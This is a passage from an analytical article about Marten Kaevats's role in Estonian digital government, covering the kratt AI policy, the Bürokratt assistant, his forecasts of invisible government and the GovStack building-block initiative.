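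The group proposed that each ministry have a chief data officer and that agencies get training, places to test software and reusable components. It also proposed a two-year online course for the public, which would cost about 250,000 euros. Companies could receive up to 50,000 euros for a pilot and up to 200,000 for introducing a product, if they paid 30% of the cost themselves. An existing scheme already offered public bodies up to 100,000 euros for trials, which they did not have to repay if a trial failed.

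The group thought Estonia should learn from pilots before committing to a long-term strategy, so it proposed starting with a short action plan and working on the strategy in 2021. The government's action plan followed in July 2019. By February 2020, according to ComplexDiscovery's *What is Kratt?*, the public sector had at least 27 AI applications. In *enter e-Estonia*, a later presentation from the state's e-Estonia Briefing Centre, Kuusk puts the number of uses at more than 130.

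These figures show that AI spread through the Estonian state, but they measure invisible government poorly. A camera that counts cars in Tallinn and a system that profiles every jobseeker in the country each add one to the total, while a program that pays a benefit by fixed rules may not be counted.

### Who started Estonian AI policy?

The e-Governance Conference says Kaevats initiated Estonian AI policy, law and practice. This is easiest to defend for policy, since he was campaigning for the kratt law before the expert group existed. But the group's report refers to the project's "initiators" in the plural, and Sikkut spoke alongside Kaevats when the Government Office announced the project.

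Sikkut has the stronger claim to the strategy. He chaired the group, and his ministry ran most of the existing AI measures and was responsible for turning the report into an action plan. Velsberg later became the public face of the programme. In Government Transformation Magazine's *Estonia's CDO on becoming AI-powered*, he explains the state's virtual assistant and its plan for an AI-powered government by 2030.

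The claim is misleading about law, because parliament never passed the kratt law. The expert group also saw no need for a single AI law. Its separate legal working group came largely from Tallinn University of Technology, and Kaevats is not on the working group's membership list.

Agencies such as the Unemployment Insurance Fund and the agricultural board that checks the meadows did the most to put AI into practice. Even the idea of invisible government was not Kaevats's alone, since the expert group described "proactive services that are as invisible as possible" as the established direction of the digital state. He was probably the AI policy's best-known advocate abroad, but he was one of several people who started it.

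### Bürokratt

Kaevats told GovInsider that Estonia was building "a personal assistant to do the all the programmatic mumbo jumbo for you", a kind of Siri for public services. The expert group called it Bürokratt. People would deal with a single assistant, while many separate AI applications passed their requests to one another in the background. In the long term, the assistant would handle official business without the user having to think about it, within limits the user had set.

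In February 2020 the government published a vision paper that called for people to be able to reach any public service by voice, from any device and through any widely used virtual assistant. In December 2021 the Economy Ministry announced that Bürokratt would go live the following year, as Horton (2021) reported in *Estonia launches world's first virtual AI-assistant for public services*. According to the European Commission's *Bürokratt programme and national virtual assistant platform and ecosystem*, an assistant that handled both speech and text was due by the end of 2025 under the EU's recovery fund. The fund set aside 53 million euros for the assistant and a project to centralise basic government IT services.

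Estonians got something more modest. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU site on digital public services, Bürokratt is meant to cover about 3,000 government e-services but is at present a network of chatbots on public authorities' websites. Apolitical's *Bürokratt*, a case study from 2026, reports that 18 organisations were using it by October 2025. By March 2026 it was working in 22 public-sector service environments, according to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an entry updated in November 2026.

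Staff had to teach the early chatbots questions and answers by hand. RIA is now moving them to large language models, which look up answers in sources that each institution chooses. RIA's electronic identity site switched first, and the agency reports better answers for less upkeep. Hosting costs an institution about 150 euros a month, plus charges for the language models. But Apolitical found few published figures on results. The OECD entry reports positive effects in most places that use Bürokratt, but notes that a correct answer does not necessarily satisfy the person who asked.

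Estonia has yet to launch assistants that act on people's behalf. The roadmap in GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its 'Siri of public services'* scheduled work on personalised agents from 2026. In June 2026, RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* still described Bürokratt as a service that helps people find information and passes them to a human when it cannot help. RIA was working out the rules and technology for autonomous assistants in a separate project, Aruait.

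Even an assistant that could file applications would only partly achieve what Kaevats wanted. People would not have to fill in the form, but they would still have to start the application. In an invisible service, the agency that owes the money would start the process itself, so the parents of a newborn would not need to use an assistant.

### The forecasts

Kaevats told Whitehouse in January 2019 that Estonia could have invisible government within five to eight years, or between January 2024 and January 2027. He also said, in an undated interview with Say, that the state could automate 85% of its bureaucracy within six years. That interview most probably took place in 2019, because Iceland, which had joined Estonia and Finland's institute for X-Road in September 2018, was already using the institute's work, and the mowing checks had completed their first year. If so, the deadline was 2025.

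The 85% forecast is hard to test because Kaevats did not explain what he was counting. He could have meant services, individual decisions or officials' working hours. A state that automated every tax statement but no child protection cases would have automated a very large share of its decisions but a much smaller share of its officials' hours. Kuusk's figure of 100% of services online does not show how many are automated, since an online service may still need both an applicant and an official.

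The figure of 85% by 2025 looks far too high by any of these measures. Automatic decisions were in use in several fields, but parliament did not pass general rules for them until mid-2026. In the same month it gave 10.98 million euros to Eesti.ai, the national AI programme, partly to make the public sector more efficient.

Kaevats's deadline for invisible government is a few weeks away, and Estonia will miss it as he defined the goal. His forecast was most accurate for services that depend on one recorded event and a fixed rule. GovInsider reported that he expected automatic services for five life events, including birth, bereavement and unemployment, by the end of the year in which they spoke. Newborns could already be registered automatically at the time. But he had promised that people would automatically receive anything they were entitled to, and they still have to find the right service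 and apply for much of it.

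## Reusable government software and independent advisory work

A state can pay a birth benefit without an application only if software in several offices works together. Kaevats wanted governments to build such services from shared, reusable parts, so that each agency would no longer have to commission its own complete system.

Estonia already worked partly this way. Kaevats told Whitehouse that digital reform there began under a top-down culture, became highly devolved in the 2000s and had followed a hybrid model since about 2012. The centre sets national standards and protocols, and each agency builds its own systems around them.

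A building block is a software component that does one common job, such as confirming who somebody is or sending a payment, for any service that needs it. Its published specification defines what it must do and how other programs can send it requests. According to ITU's *Scalable e-Government Solutions for Developing Countries* (2021), a block can be open-source software or a commercial product, as long as it works with the other blocks and is useful in more than one sector. A ministry could therefore switch to another payment product that follows the same specification and leave its benefit program largely unchanged, though it would still have to move its records.

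### A benefit assembled from shared parts

GovStack, an initiative Kaevats's biographies say he co-founded, uses a maternity benefit as a teaching example. In GovStack's course slides, *Empowering societies to chart their digital futures*, a department wants to pay mothers every month until their child is five. Reporting a birth should start the process, the money should go to an account on the mother's phone, and she should be able to manage the benefit in another organisation's app.

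GovStack's information mediator, which carries data between programs, would pass the report of the birth to the benefit program. The identity block would confirm who the mother is, and the registry block would store her record. The workflow block would run the steps in order, including the department's own check that she qualifies. Each month the scheduler would send an alert, the payments block would transfer the money and check it against the budget, and the messaging block could tell her it had arrived. If she wanted to use the app, the consent block would record her agreement to share her data with it.

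In the same course, a second department wants to make a single emergency payment to farmers after a natural disaster. It can use the same identity, registry, data-exchange and payment blocks. But it also needs income data, it pays into bank accounts, and some farmers will have to withdraw cash in a remote area hit by the disaster. The department still has to decide which farmers qualify and how to get banknotes to that area.

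Sharing saves money because the government builds each common function once. If ten departments need the same five functions, the government pays for five shared components and the work of connecting each department, rather than for fifty separate components.

ITU gives estimates from two governments. In June 2019, 91 Australian agencies ran 284 websites on one content management system. The system cost $5.9 million to operate in 2018–2019, while Deloitte modelled the cost of hosting the sites separately at more than $73 million. Saudi Arabia's Digital Government Authority estimated that a shared service for remote signatures would cost 17 million riyals over three years, against 490 million if more than 140 agencies each ran their own. Both estimates compare sharing with the most wasteful alternative, in which no agencies cooperate. They cover sharing within one country, so they don't show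 how much a government would save by adopting an international specification.

A country that adopts the blocks must still provide an accurate register of births, phone coverage for mothers, and a law that sets who qualifies for the benefit and how much they receive. According to ITU, it also needs data protection rules, trained officials, data centres, cybersecurity and enough political will to make agencies cooperate.

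### The architecture paper

Some of these ideas had appeared in an Estonian paper, *Next Generation Digital Government Architecture* (Vaher, 2020), eight months before GovStack began. Kristo Vaher, the government's chief technology officer, proposed a new technical foundation for the state. His main worry was the age of Estonia's systems. Ministries preferred commissioning new software to maintaining what they had, and the country had neither the people nor the money to rebuild everything every five years.

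Part of the problem was monoliths, large single programs whose parts engineers cannot easily change separately. Vaher wanted to replace them with microservices, small programs that each do one job, and to have these react to events. For example, a hospital's system might post a message about a birth once in a shared "message room", and the programs that register children and pay benefits would each receive it.

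The paper opens with an Estonian couple on holiday in Helsinki whose baby starts to arrive early. They ask a phone for help, and a virtual assistant books a car, alerts a hospital and asks permission to send the mother's medical data to Finland. After the birth, it prepares the family's benefits at home. The story closely resembles the example Kaevats had been giving interviewers.

Vaher credits Kaevats with originating the Bürokratt idea and writes that many of the paper's concepts came from brainstorming meetings and "homework" with him. This is better evidence of Kaevats's influence than his speaker biographies, because it comes from a colleague describing their joint work. But Vaher does not specify which concepts came from Kaevats. He also calls Siim Sikkut the "core enabler and chief investor" in the paper's ideas and thanks six other people for their contributions. The paper was a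 draft for debate, and Vaher describes many of its proposals as hypotheses that needed research.

### GovStack

On 27 October 2020, ITU announced GovStack's founding partnership, for which it had signed a joint declaration with Estonia's foreign ministry, Germany's development ministry and the Digital Impact Alliance, a body within the United Nations Foundation (ITU, 2020). The partners planned a model platform of reusable components that countries with few resources could learn from and adapt. The approach extended a framework that ITU and the Alliance had published in 2019. ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin told the Internet Governance Forum that investment in digital development had produced disappointing results because uncoordinated projects kept reinventing the same things (IGF, 2021).

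The German statement in the announcement repeats part of Vaher's paper almost word for word. According to both, governments that have not yet digitised their services can choose "cloud, microservices and artificial intelligence" without decades of old systems holding them back. Whoever drafted the statement probably used the Estonian paper or a text based on it. GovStack's later design guidance, *Building Block Design Principles and Considerations*, also recommends that blocks communicate through "rooms", much as Vaher proposed.

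GovStack mainly writes specifications and leaves governments to build or buy the software. *GovStack Creates Building Blocks for e-Government*, an article from Estonia's development agency, ESTDEV, reports that the project had eleven technical working groups by December 2021 and had identified 19 building blocks a year later. Volunteers and government-nominated experts wrote the specifications together. Margus Mägi, who led the project for Estonia, said that working with such a diverse group required "nerves of steel". Biometric Update's *GovStack spec launches aimed at nations short on development resources* describes the June 2023 launch, by which time more than 80 experts from over 40 organisations had contributed. GovStack has continued to revise the specifications and lists a release for the first quarter of 2026.

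The test environment, which took longer, was meant to let governments combine software products using dummy data, so they could see which databases a service needs or what happens if they build one part before another. Bogdan-Martin said in December 2021 that the partners were creating it. A year later ESTDEV still described it as under development, and at the 2023 launch it remained a goal.

The Estonian company ADM Interactive was developing three public online services in Kenya on GovStack principles in May 2025, according to ESTDEV's *GovStack*. ESTDEV funded the project, and local groups took part. ADM Interactive's chief executive, Riho Pihelpuu, presented the work at a Tallinn conference as proof that the approach has practical value. ESTDEV reports less duplication and a better user experience, but gives no figures for either.

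Ukraine's partnership with GovStack began in 2022. *Ukrainian models serve as a blueprint for other countries*, an interview from the German development agency GIZ, explains that the partners first aligned Diia.Engine, a Ukrainian platform for public services, with GovStack's standards. Diia.Engine now appears on GovMarket, GovStack's marketplace for government software. The Ukrainian digital ministry, GIZ and the Eurasia Foundation are also creating a digital wallet, based on Ukraine's Diia app, that other countries could reuse.

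Ukraine's experience is good evidence that engineers can fit existing national software to a common standard. It is weaker evidence that GovStack can achieve its original purpose of helping countries with few digital services build them, because Ukraine already had a strong platform. GIZ counts more than 20 countries as involved, but this figure does not distinguish countries that run GovStack-based services from those that only attend workshops.

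### Kaevats's part in GovStack

Kaevats's biography in ITU's *High-Level Dialogue* (2021) describes him as a co-founder, since 2020, of GovStack, "a global public sector start-up". The e-Governance Conference also called him a co-founder two years later. The claim is somewhat more credible because ITU was a founding partner and published the biography only months after the launch, although speakers usually supply their own biographies.

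GovStack's course materials list the four organisations, and no individuals, as its founders. The founding announcement quotes Raul Siem, then Estonia's minister of foreign trade and information technology, but does not mention Kaevats, who worked in the Government Office rather than in the ministry that signed the declaration. He is also not on the list of working group members in GovStack's *Tech Community*.

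Kaevats represented Estonia at GovStack events on 19 May and 5 July 2021, in the project's first year. By December, Nele Leosk of the foreign ministry was speaking for the country at the Internet Governance Forum, and Mägi and later Marika Popp led the Estonian side of the project. Kaevats most likely helped conceive and launch GovStack, and others then did most of the building. "Co-founder" is a reasonable informal description of that role, though GovStack's own documents do not confirm it.

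At both events he spoke more about institutions than software. In May he argued that a digital society has little to do with technology and depends on people's capacity to adapt, according to Digital Watch's *High-level dialogue* (2021). In July he said that monolithic systems often reflect how a government organises itself, as ITU's *Outcome report* (2021) records. A version of this observation is known in software engineering as Conway's law, which Vaher's paper covers in its own section. For example, three ministries that guard their own data will tend to commission three systems that don't share data. Kaevats recommended microservices because a country could introduce them gradually and adapt them to its needs. He told the session that no single solution would suit every government.

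### Upkeep, local conditions and donors

GovStack's course compares its method with two alternatives. A country could copy another country's entire system, which is quick but may fail where literacy, infrastructure or political freedom differ. It could also combine existing open-source products, which are proven in use but often overlap and do not fit together. GovStack chose to standardise the parts first. It acknowledges in its slides that this is slow, requires large investments before it brings benefits, and can produce compromises far from what users need.

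The building blocks also need maintenance. GovStack's design guidance calls for continuous funding, on the grounds that this should lower costs in the long run. Sharing leaves a government with less code to maintain, but a fault in a shared payments block could stop every benefit payment at once. Vaher had complained that even Estonia neglected maintenance, and poorer countries are unlikely to find it easier. In *One Year On* (2021), GovStack was still planning research into how governments could finance, buy and maintain building blocks.

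Local law complicates matters further. GovStack's design principles require everything to be "deletable", so that people can have their data erased, but they also require comprehensive logs. A country that audits its benefit payments cannot let recipients erase every record of them, so its parliament has to decide which data officials must keep and for how long.

The guidance openly describes other local obstacles. A country may have few IT specialists, unreliable electricity or many people without phones and computers, and some communities may distrust new technology because they lost jobs to earlier changes. GovStack recommends that blocks tolerate weak connections and power cuts, and that services reach people by text message or voice where necessary. It also offers a playbook and training for officials. These measures address real problems, but software and training cannot force a ministry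 to share its data with another.

The concern about dependence on donors is harder to answer. Two of GovStack's founders are government ministries, and in 2020 the Digital Impact Alliance relied on the Gates Foundation and the British and Swedish governments. Estonian aid pays for the services in Kenya, while the Eurasian Development Bank funds GovStack training in Central Asia and the Caucasus, according to ITU's *Regional Initiatives for CIS*. Nearly five years after the launch, the founders had not settled how GovStack would support itself. In a *reply letter from State Secretary Flasbarth* (2025), Germany's development ministry asked Estonia for comments on options for GovStack's future organisation, governance and finances. It said it remained fully committed to the initiative.

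Because the specifications are public, countries can keep using them if a donor leaves. A government with open-source software can also hire another firm to maintain it. But someone must still pay that firm and update the specifications as security threats and technology change. If the Kenyan government does not take over the cost of its three services, for example, published specifications will not keep them running.

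### Consulting and the record on AI

After leaving the Government Office, Kaevats became an independent consultant. His 2023 page for the e-Governance Conference describes him as a "Digital Advisor and Government Architect" who helps organisations with their digital transformation. The title recalls his master's degree in architecture and city planning from the Estonian Academy of Arts and "governance architecture", his name for his work in office. According to his 2021 ITU biography, the aim of this work is to build government systems that can adapt to an unpredictable future.

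The conference page does not name his clients or any later advisory posts, so the influence of his consulting is hard to judge. It also contains no new argument about AI.

Most of his publicly recorded views on AI date from 2017 to 2021. He told PINC that AI was "the next step for e-governance" and that the possibilities were endless, on an undated speaker's page from his years in office. His known proposals therefore predate the large language models that now answer questions in some of Bürokratt's chatbots and the 2026 plan to give AI agents identity codes.
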